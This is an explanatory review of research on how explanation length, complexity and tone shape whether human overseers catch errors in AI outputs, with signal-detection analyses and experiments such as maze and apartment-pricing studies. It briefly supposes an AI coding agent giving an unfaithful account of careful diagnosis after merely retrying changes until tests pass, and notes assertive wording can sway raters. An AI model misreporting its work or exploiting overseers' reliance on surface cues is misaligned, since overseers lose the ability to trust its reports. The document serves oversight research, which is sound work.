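# Explanation complexity and how human overseers judge AI behaviour

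## What evaluators judge and how their accuracy is measured

In human oversight of AI, people check what AI systems produce or do and can accept or reject it. Suppose a hospital asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix a fault in its booking software. The agent changes forty lines of code and adds a few paragraphs explaining what caused the fault and why the change removes it. The manager who must approve the change knows the booking system well but has never written software. She can follow the paragraphs but cannot tell from the code whether the change will work, so her verdict rests largely on an explanation written by the system she is checking.

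The manager is an evaluator, a person who decides whether an AI output or action is right, safe or acceptable. An evaluator whose verdict governs training or approval is usually called an overseer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats her situation as a scientific problem. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* considers cases in which the model knows more about the task than the people who rate its work, someone could in principle establish the quality of that work, and developers use the ratings to train the model. One of AISI's examples is code that human judges cannot assess just by reading it. The general problem of how to reward the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it is called scalable oversight.

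Alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people prefer, depends on human verdicts at many points. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that people curate training data, supply the preferences that models learn from, audit systems and oversee them at work. If someone mistakenly approves a single action, one fault gets through, but a mistaken approval in training rewards whatever produced the fault. The paper names five bottlenecks in human supervision. Two of them, limited attention and expertise-limited verification, directly describe the hospital manager's trouble. A third, biased and context-sensitive judgement, could let the wording of an explanation sway her. The other two, contested values and limited counterfactual reasoning, have less to do with explanations.

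### Four judging tasks

Experiments on explanations give people quite different tasks, and readers can easily mistake a result about one task for a result about another.

In the simplest task, the evaluator sees a question, the AI's answer and perhaps an explanation, and decides whether the answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave this task to high school graduates, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to engage with the explanations, but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement.

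An evaluator judging a sequence of actions must first find the step that needs checking, so skill at checking single answers is of limited help. A good finish can also hide an early mistake. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for language models that judge computer-use agents, includes a case in which the agent gets a shape wrong and then recolours and exports it exactly as the user asked. The session looks successful to any judge who does not go back to the shape. One item in the benchmark runs to 195 steps. People have similar trouble. In the user studies behind *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but consequential errors in a display that listed an agent's steps with summaries in between. A redesigned interface helped them find errors faster and raised their confidence, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

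Simulation means predicting what the system will do next. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such a task with 1,150 online participants. The participants studied images with the labels an image classifier had assigned and, in most conditions, heat maps of the pixels that had mattered to it. They then predicted its labels for new images without heat maps, and were scored on whether they matched the classifier's label, even when that label was wrong. In one data set the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, and a participant who worked this out could predict its mistakes as well as its successes. To judge whether a label was correct, an overseer would also need to recognise the animal. Conversely, a mathematician can find a gap in a model's proof without being able to predict what the model will write next.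 The best heat-map method raised prediction scores by about a third on huskies and wolves, but no method beat the condition without heat maps on a set of photographs half of which the classifier had mislabelled.

Researchers can also ask people to rate qualities of the explanation itself, such as clarity or helpfulness. These ratings are easy to collect, but higher ratings can accompany worse error detection. Palod and colleagues asked participants after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly when they found the model's raw reasoning helpful, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. Part of this gap reflects the problems rather than the readers, because most of the answers that came with unhelpful reasoning were wrong. Even so, a high rating did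 not indicate that the reader had judged well.

### Complexity, tone and faithfulness

Explanation complexity is the amount a reader must process. It has several components, e.g. length, the number of reasoning steps, the number of distinct concepts, the difficulty of the sentences and the technical vocabulary, and they need not rise together. Readability formulas capture only some of them. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade that a text demands:

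grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "The ring is flat over the base" has seven words and eight syllables, which gives it a reading grade of 0.6, below first-grade level. But it is a statement in abstract algebra, and most adults would not understand it. A low grade therefore shows that the words and sentences are short, but not whether the reader knows the concepts.

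Length is also hard to vary alone. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models as overseers of restaurant recommendations and varied the explanation given with each: no explanation, a four-step summary, a seven-step walkthrough, or an eight-step version that explicitly claimed to have re-examined one of the user's requirements. Each version was longer than the one before and also asserted more checking. After further analysis, Chen and colleagues attributed the effect on verdicts to the asserted checking rather than to length alone. An experiment that compared only short and long explanations would not have shown this.

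Tone is the manner of an explanation apart from its content, mainly how assertive, hedged or warm it is. "The fault was a time-zone error" and "I think the fault was probably a time-zone error" give the same diagnosis in different tones. Tone and content overlap somewhat, since a hedge may indicate how likely the diagnosis is to be right. AISI notes that people can judge the trustworthiness of human experts by surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, even when they lack the expertise. AISI considers it an open question whether similar signals exist for AI models in expert domains.

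Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what produced the output. A clear explanation can be unfaithful. For example, the hospital's agent might describe a careful diagnosis when it had tried one change after another until the tests passed. Palod and colleagues showed some participants the reasoning that a model had generated on its way to the answer, and showed others a justification that a different model wrote afterwards. Participants rated the justification helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, against 56.5% for the reasoning, even though the model that wrote the justification had played no part in reaching the answer. Raw reasoning can also be unfaithful, and Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which it failed to reflect what drove the model's answer. A more faithful explanation is not always more useful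 to the reader. As Colin and colleagues point out, a complete list of a classifier's parameters would be entirely faithful but far too complex to understand, while a simplified account is easier to understand but may mislead.

### Measuring the verdicts

Measurement usually starts with two kinds of error, over-reliance (accepting a wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting a right one). Evaluators are calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that when they feel 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time. Explanations can affect confidence and accuracy differently. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who had seen the AI's prediction became more confident when they were then shown an explanation, but no more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an agent and were often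 highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

Neither error rate shows by itself whether an evaluator can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Someone who accepts everything has no under-reliance at all, and someone who rejects everything has no over-reliance. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions on noisy evidence, separates the ability from the inclination, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. In its simplest version, every output leaves the evaluator with some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from right and wrong outputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The evaluator rejects whatever exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of wrong outputs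 that she rejects and F the share of right outputs that she rejects. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. (Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite z, and researchers adjust them slightly first.) Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves, and a d' of 0 means that the evaluator cannot tell right from wrong at all. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means a leaning towards acceptance and a negative c a leaning towards rejection. Chen and colleagues use the same signs. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reverses them, with a negative c for people who tend to accept, so a reader who compares studies has to check the convention.

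The percentage of correct verdicts mixes sensitivity (d') with response bias. The signal detection entry in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test, although both have a d' of about 2.0. Their scores differ because the lower scorer is more willing to say that a face is familiar.

This can mislead in oversight. In an invented example, an evaluator first reviews 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, without explanations, and then reviews a comparable 100 with explanations.

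| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 14 | 8 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 80) | 24 | 8 |
| Outputs accepted (of 100) | 62 | 84 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 70 | 80 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| d' | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.77 |

Without explanations, z(H) is 0.524 and z(F) is −0.524. With them, the values are −0.253 and −1.282. The evaluator now agrees with the system on 84 outputs instead of 62, and ten more of her verdicts are correct. But she tells right outputs from wrong ones no better than before, and she accepts 12 wrong outputs instead of 6. Her accuracy rose only because there are four times as many right outputs as wrong ones. She would also have made 80 correct verdicts if she had accepted all 100 outputs without reading them.

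Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, report a similar pattern in real data. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on safety-relevant tasks, such as spotting unsafe agent plans. One form of AI assistance split each task into subtasks and usually filled in the answers for the rater to review. This assistance raised the accuracy of three-person committees from 62.5% to 64.5%. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items the model got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on items it got right. These figures imply a d' between 0.4 and 0.5 in both conditions, though the conversion is crude because some tasks had more than two possible answers. The assistance also went well beyond an explanation. Shi and colleagues call the comparison observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole drop.

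In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw the separate outputs that a multi-modal system had combined into its advice. When those outputs agreed, participants followed the advice more often and caught fewer of its errors, even though the experimenters had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the outputs agreed.

Acceptance can also rise together with sensitivity. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided justifications and raw reasoning persuade without informing, and that only explanations which argue both for and against an answer improve discrimination. Their own acceptance rates, converted to d' and c, are less clear-cut:

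| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

In these results, sensitivity was higher with all three explanations, and raw reasoning did about as well as the two-sided version. Only the two-sided version left response bias unchanged. With 25 people in each condition, differences in d' of this size could easily be due to chance.

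Explanations can also push the threshold the other way, toward rejection. The language-model overseers that Chen and colleagues tested caught nearly every planted error regardless of the explanation, because the evidence against the recommendation was always on screen. But as the explanations grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out more generally that neither accuracy scores nor scores for agreement with the AI reveal such shifts.

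According to *Beyond AI advice*, a leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt them when the person is more accurate. That calculation treats all errors alike, which may not suit an overseer looking for rare and serious failures. AISI expects human auditors to face streams of material that are nearly all fine. If 10 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, the evaluator in the first table, working without explanations, would reject 7 of them along with 297 sound ones. The evaluator would be under considerable pressure to accept more, and accuracy would be a poor check on this, since accepting everything would score 99%.

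All these measures require someone to know which outputs were wrong. Shi and colleagues used only data sets whose answer labels were at least 90% accurate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks that are hard to supervise and have no clear criterion of success. Researchers can estimate d' on problems with an answer key, but they have to argue separately that the result applies to work that nobody can yet mark.

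## How complexity changes whether an explanation is checked

A hospital manager can approve an AI agent's change without reading its explanation, or after reading all of it but testing none of its claims. In both cases, her approved decision is only as reliable as the agent, however clear the explanation is. The complexity of an explanation therefore matters first because it affects whether she checks it at all.

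Most of the evidence on this question comes from studies of people who used AI advice on small paid tasks, not of overseers. The explanations in the earlier experiments were highlighted paths, rules or formulas rather than paragraphs from a language model.

### Checking as a choice about effort

By the early 2020s, experiments had repeatedly shown that people accept wrong AI advice at least as often when it comes with an explanation as when it doesn't. One interpretation was that the mere presence of an explanation biases people, by raising their trust or anchoring them to the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is at least partly a choice about effort, even if people make it without noticing. Someone who receives AI advice can defer to it, do the task alone, or use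 the explanation to check the advice. Deferring takes no effort, while the other two options take effort but may produce a better answer. People tend to choose whichever option seems to offer the best result for the effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues give this account in words, but it is easy to write as an inequality. Let v be the value of a right answer to the reader, p the chance that the AI is right, q the chance that she would be right working alone, and r the chance that she ends up with the right answer after checking the explanation. Let C_task be the effort of doing the task and C_check the effort of checking, in the same units as v. She checks when

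r·v − C_check > p·v and r·v − C_check > q·v − C_task

Checking is better than deferring when (r − p)·v > C_check, meaning that the gain in accuracy multiplied by the stakes exceeds the effort of checking. If checking and working alone are about equally accurate, checking is better when it takes less effort than doing the task.

Suppose a reader earns 50 cents for solving a maze puzzle correctly, and the AI is right 80% of the time. On a hard maze, she would be right 90% of the time alone and 95% of the time after checking the AI's explanation. Solving the hard maze alone takes 12 cents' worth of effort. Checking takes 3 cents' worth if the explanation is a path drawn on the maze, and 10 if it is the same path in written directions. On an easy maze, she is always right, and solving it or following the drawn path takes 2 cents' worth of effort. The effort figures are invented.

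| | Defer | Work alone | Check | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, drawn path | 40.0 | 33.0 | 44.5 | Check |
| Hard maze, written directions | 40.0 | 33.0 | 37.5 | Defer |
| Easy maze, drawn path | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | Check or work alone |
| Hard maze, drawn path, reward of 1 cent | 0.8 | −11.1 | −2.05 | Defer |

Someone solving a maze with an AI's help defers to it when the explanation is a set of written directions, although checking would make her more accurate. On an easy maze, the explanation changes nothing because she would have found the exit anyway. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) applies this reasoning to an earlier experiment on reading comprehension. Participants could check the AI's work by doing the exercise themselves or by studying its summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so, unsurprisingly, they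 accepted the AI's answer.

On the hard maze, the person also follows written directions from an AI that is less accurate than she is. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives the same result from a formal model in which a person can only accept the AI's advice or solve the task herself. Solving takes effort, so it can be rational for her to follow an AI that is right less often than she is. The paper proposes paying a bonus for independent decisions to offset this.

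In this inequality, the gain from checking cannot exceed (1 − p)·v, so greater reliability weakens the reason to check any single output. When the AI is right 80% of the time, a perfect check is worth at most a fifth of the stakes, or 10 cents in the example. At the earlier example's rate of 10 wrong outputs in 1,000, it is worth at most half a cent, but the explanation takes just as long to read. An overseer who reviews mostly sound work will therefore keep checking only if she places a very high value on catching a rare error, or if each check takes very little effort.

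### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online participants, who had to find which of four possible exits was a maze's true exit. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilots. When the AI was wrong, the path in its explanation ran through a wall, so anyone who followed the path closely enough would find the mistake.

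The researchers varied task difficulty by using mazes of 10×10, 25×25 and 50×50 squares. They varied explanation difficulty by either drawing the AI's path on the maze or listing it beside the maze in words ("left, up, right, up"). They varied the stakes by paying 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. Their estimates are on the scale of a statistical model, not in percentage points. In the table, a positive number means more over-reliance in the condition named first.

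| Comparison | Maze | Participants | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs drawn path | Easy | 170 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation vs drawn path | Medium | 170 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation vs drawn path | Hard | 170 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions vs drawn path | Medium | 170 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions vs drawn path | Hard | 170 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
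| 1 cent vs 50 cents | Hard | 114 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The results mostly fit the account. The drawn path reduced over-reliance on hard mazes and made no detectable difference on easy ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a reduction on medium mazes but did not find a clear one. Comparing the written and drawn paths is especially informative because both contained the same information. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had written directions over-relied about as much as those who had no explanation. They may have chosen not to check and ignored the directions, or they may have tried to follow them and lost their place. Acceptance rates alone cannot distinguish between the two.

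A further experiment comes closer to measuring the choice. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between a fixed reward for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller reward for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller reward until the two options seemed equally attractive. Out of 100 credits, participants were willing to give up about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions, and about 17 more for an explanation on a medium maze than on an easy one. People seem to notice how much work an explanation saves them.

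In the most striking condition, the AI's path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong answers each, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could be a few per cent. The blue line also comes close to labelling the answer as wrong. Developers who could generate such a line reliably for real tasks could use it to correct the answer instead.

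It is less clear how far the account extends to written explanations of written work. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried to test it with questions about Wikipedia passages, where the AI's explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They suspect that their hard version, which used five paragraphs instead of one, was barely harder, since many participants reported skimming or searching for key words. The maze explanations also always exposed the AI's error, whereas a language model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. A reader who follows every step of such an explanation may be no more accurate afterwards. If so, r stays at p in the inequality, and checking is not worth even a small effort.

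Later work suggests that people may also fail to check AI for social reasons, even when checking is easy. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population whose members influence one another. Over-reliance spread when members could see others using AI without checking it. Making verification visible reduced the resulting harm, but making it easier did not. The simulation has yet to be fitted to human data, but something similar could happen in a review team where everyone can see how quickly colleagues approve things.

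### Which kinds of complexity cost the most

Turning a drawn path into words makes an explanation harder in several ways at once. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied these sources of difficulty one or two at a time. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions. Participants worked with an imaginary system that recommended food or medicine to aliens, so nobody could have prior knowledge of the setting. Each explanation was a decision set, a list of rules such as "if it is raining, dairy or vegetables". Participants decided whether a recommendation agreed with the rules, which was the task closest to oversight. They also predicted recommendations and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

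New concepts added the most time. A concept was a combination of conditions that several rules relied on, such as a kind of weather together with a mood. Each new concept added about 6 seconds to the time for a correct answer, compared with about 1 second for each additional rule and about 2 seconds for each additional item in the outcome of every rule. The effect of concepts was statistically significant in both the food and medicine versions, while the effect of length was significant in only one. Repeating the same conditions in more rules had no significant effect.

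Part of this difference comes from the design. Lage and colleagues made every concept necessary for reaching the answer, to stop participants from skimming, but participants could scan a list of rules for the one that applied. A longer explanation may take little extra effort mainly when readers can skip most of it. Readers may also have skipped most of the text in the Wikipedia passages.

Lage and colleagues also compared spelling out a concept's combination of conditions every time with defining the concept once and then referring to it by name. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled everything out, even though using names made the individual rules shorter. The reason is uncertain, but looking up a definition and returning to the rule may have taken longer than reading a long rule. This suggests that defining new terms to save words can make an agent's explanation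 slower to check.

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they believe this is why complexity slowed participants down instead. The result therefore applies to people who had committed to checking and could take as long as they needed. Someone with fifty outputs to review in an hour must hurry or skip some. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to engage with explanations of predictions about individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

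### More detail and missed mistakes

Lage's participants had to use the rules to answer, but evaluators can often answer without using an explanation, and they then divide their attention between its details and the case itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple statistical model. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw the formula behind it, with either two or eight features. The predictions were identical across groups for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

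Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. Participants were also shown an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model set its price far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms relative to bathrooms. Participants who saw the formula stayed closer to that price than those who did not, even though the formula showed how much each bathroom added. This happened in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, and again in the second, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels. In these experiments, a better ability to simulate the model did not come with a better ability to catch its mistakes, as the distinction between these tasks would suggest.

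Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers overloaded participants, who then failed to notice the odd layout. The next two experiments give this some support. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and the formula no longer affected how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the price if they saw no warning, but it made no significant difference if they did.

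In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who knew the formula guessed a high price and may have stayed near it, which could also explain the effect. But the effect remained when the fourth experiment dropped this guess, which favours overload. Nobody measured attention directly, though, and the warning pointed participants to the feature they needed. Its effect shows that they could adjust the price once they noticed the problem, but it doesn't show that an overseer would know what to look for.

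The detail in the maze explanations let people see mistakes, such as a path drawn through a wall. The apartment formula was equally faithful and needed only simple arithmetic, but nothing in it marked three bathrooms as strange for a one-bedroom apartment. Readers had to notice this themselves, and the formula drew their attention elsewhere.

### The length of language-model explanations

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used explanations written by a modern language model, and it examined their length directly. Twenty-four professionals judged 15 answers that GPT-5 wrote to items from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking. One item gave a statement about free speech and asked whether it depended on a certain assumption. Each answer contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and was 42 to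 150 words long. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis intact.

Friedman and colleagues sorted the answers into thirds by word count. They had predicted that people would do best with medium-length answers, partly because an earlier study of note-taking had found better test results with a moderate amount of AI help. The table below gives the estimates from their statistical model, with sensitivity and response bias added in the last two columns. For short answers, the hit rate H is 0.245 and the false-alarm rate F is 1 − 0.715 = 0.285, so sensitivity is d' = z(H) − z(F) = −0.690 − (−0.568) = −0.12.

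| Length | Wrong answers caught (95% interval) | Right answers accepted (95% interval) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | −0.12 | 0.63 |
| Medium | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Long | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) | 0.32 | 0.66 |

At face value, the effect is large. Sensitivity was effectively zero with short answers, much higher with medium-length ones, and most of the way back to zero with long ones.

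However, the estimates are very imprecise. The medium condition's d' would be about 0.2 if both of its rates were at the lower ends of their intervals, and the long condition's would be about 1.4 if both of its rates were at the upper ends. All four rates are unlikely to be at these extremes at once, so this comparison exaggerates the uncertainty. Even so, the data do not rule out that long answers were as easy to judge as medium ones, or easier.

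The larger problem is that each question had an answer of only one length, so the comparison between lengths is also a comparison between questions. With seven wrong answers spread over three groups, each group had only two or three on average, and a single answer with an obvious contradiction could have produced much of the peak in the middle. Friedman and colleagues let each question have its own baseline difficulty in their statistical model, and argue that this keeps differences between questions out of the length effect. With so few questions, the model can only partly separate the two. The lengths were also close together. The median answer had 70 words, so every short answer had between 42 and 70, and it would be odd if a few dozen words alone doubled the rate at which people caught errors.

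The planted errors also limit the result. The analysis was sound and only the conclusion was wrong, so participants could catch the error by noticing that the last line did not follow from the rest. Some did, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But a language model can also rely on a false premise or a faulty step and draw a conclusion that follows from it. A longer explanation might make such a mistake easier to find by spelling out the step, or harder to find by surrounding it with sound ones. The study did not test either possibility. The researchers also did not separate length from reading time or include a condition without explanations.

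Participants generally leaned towards accepting answers, and this pattern depends less on the division by length. In every group, they accepted most of the right answers and missed about half or more of the wrong ones, and c is positive. The "sweet spot" that Friedman and colleagues describe in the middle is better treated as a hypothesis. They propose a follow-up using answers with the same content but lengths of 50, 100 and 150 words.

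### When more detail helps

The best-supported conclusion is that detail helps when it gives the reader an easy way to test something that matters. Suppose the hospital's agent adds a paragraph that names one booking the old code moved to the wrong day and lists the steps to reproduce the error on a test copy. The explanation is now longer, but the manager knows the booking system and can try the steps in a minute or two. In the inequality, r rises by more than enough to offset the added effort. The test is limited because the agent chose the example, and one correct booking is weak evidence about the others.

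If the agent instead adds a paragraph on how a programming library converts time zones, the explanation grows by the same amount. Every sentence may be accurate, but this manager cannot test any of them, so C_check rises and r stays the same. A programmer might find the same paragraph very useful, because the usefulness of a detail depends on what the reader already knows.

A detailed explanation can lead people to skip checking it if they treat reading it as testing it, or take its length as a sign of quality. The evidence for this is indirect. In the study of calibrated reliance described earlier, explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate. Some of Friedman's participants found the step-by-step reasoning sound but deferred to a conclusion that contradicted it. People who could see the apartment formula still overlooked the extra bathrooms. None of these studies recorded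 what people did between opening the explanation and giving a verdict, so it is unclear whether they had stopped checking or had checked badly.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest having people make their own judgement first and hiding a model's details until someone asks for them. Their third experiment gives some support to judging first, but they did not test hiding the details. If the results for Lage's rules also hold for written explanations, total length matters less than how much the reader has to read before she can test anything. A long explanation that opens with a testable claim and lets her skip the rest could then take less effort to check than a short one full of newly defined terms.

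## Length, technical language and tone as signs of correctness

An overseer who has not tested an explanation still has to accept or reject the output. If she cannot judge the content, or checking it would take too much effort, she can go by features she can see at a glance, such as the explanation's length, its technical vocabulary and how confident it sounds. The hospital manager might approve the agent's change because the explanation reads as if an experienced programmer wrote it.

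People also judge one another's explanations by length, technical language and tone, often with good reason. Someone who has never programmed would struggle to write three paragraphs that sound like a programmer's, so the style is some evidence of skill. But a language model can produce the same style whether or not its code fix works.

The evidence closest to oversight comes from studies in which crowdworkers rated model outputs, much as raters do when developers collect feedback for training. Other experiments tested people who were using AI advice, and older psychology experiments tested people who were judging other people's writing.

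### When a cheap cue is worth using

A cue is useful to the extent that it is more common with right outputs than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds of being right after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | right) / P(cue | wrong)

Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and its explanations sound confident in 90% of the right cases and 45% of the wrong ones. A confident explanation is then twice as likely when the output is right, so it raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. A hesitant one lowers the chance of a right output to about 42%. If the manager accepted only the outputs with confident explanations, she would reject 55% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, a d' of 1.41, without understanding any of the code.

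Now suppose the developer releases a version that sounds confident 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The ratio is 1, so a confident explanation leaves the odds at 4 to 1. If the manager keeps her old rule, she rejects a tenth of both the wrong and the right outputs. Her d' is 0 and her c is 1.28, a strong leaning towards acceptance. The explanations would look much as they did before, so she would notice the change only if she later learned which outputs had failed.

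### Assertive text and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined whether crowdworkers rely on such cues when they rate language models. They suspected that annotators would judge by surface properties more than by facts, because facts take effort to check. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions.

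In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, one group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error and another group rated their overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often. The researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues think that people quickly form an overall impression, which then affects how they judge each error.

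In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about style. One asked for an authoritative, persuasive answer, as if from someone very knowledgeable, and another for a cautious, uncertain one. A third asked for complex language with long words and technical terms, and a fourth for short words, as if speaking to a child. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 outputs, including some written without any style instruction. The researchers annotated about 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of outputs marked as containing each kind of error.

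| Style instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Request misrepresented: crowd | Request misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

In every style, crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive text. From the cautious to the assertive versions, the rate of errors reported by crowdworkers fell by more than two thirds, while the rate reported by the researchers roughly doubled. Assertiveness was therefore a misleading sign of accuracy here. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why they had fewer errors.

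The instructions told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of responses, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them less than three minutes. In that time they checked both responses for seven kinds of error and rated the quality of each.

The results for complexity are weaker. The crowd's estimates of factual errors did not differ significantly between simple and complex text, while the researchers found fewer errors in complex text (18.6%, compared with 25.0% in simple text). If they divided their 300 outputs evenly among the five versions, each version had about 60, and the difference is about four outputs, too few to conclude that complexity was a valid cue that the crowd missed. When Hosking and colleagues grouped outputs by how complex they seemed to readers, the complex-seeming ones had somewhat fewer errors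 marked. But readers also tended to rate simple text as less assertive, so tone may explain some of this pattern.

These figures are not enough to calculate d' for the crowdworkers, because they do not show whether the crowdworkers marked the same outputs as the researchers. The researchers also acknowledge that they were not neutral judges, since they were testing their own hypothesis.

Quality ratings rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68) and perceived complexity (0.53). Assertive wording may have made answers seem better, or people may hear good answers as assertive. The style instructions give better evidence about cause. Asking the models for assertive or complex text raised quality ratings slightly, and the cautious versions got the lowest ratings. However, cautious instructions also increased the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which gave readers other reasons to dislike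 those versions. To the extent that tone raises ratings, developers who train on them reward an assertive manner along with good answers.

The models, which include Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, all date from 2023. Newer models probably make fewer plain mistakes in a product description, so the error rates in the table are out of date. The crowd's tendency to trust assertive text may have changed less, since it depends on the readers and how much time they have.

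### Length and the reader's confidence

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how the phrase introducing an answer affected whether people relied on it in a simulated trivia task. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time after "I am certain it's". Results differed even between phrases that seem nearly synonymous, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's". The reported percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases may mean little, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be due to chance.

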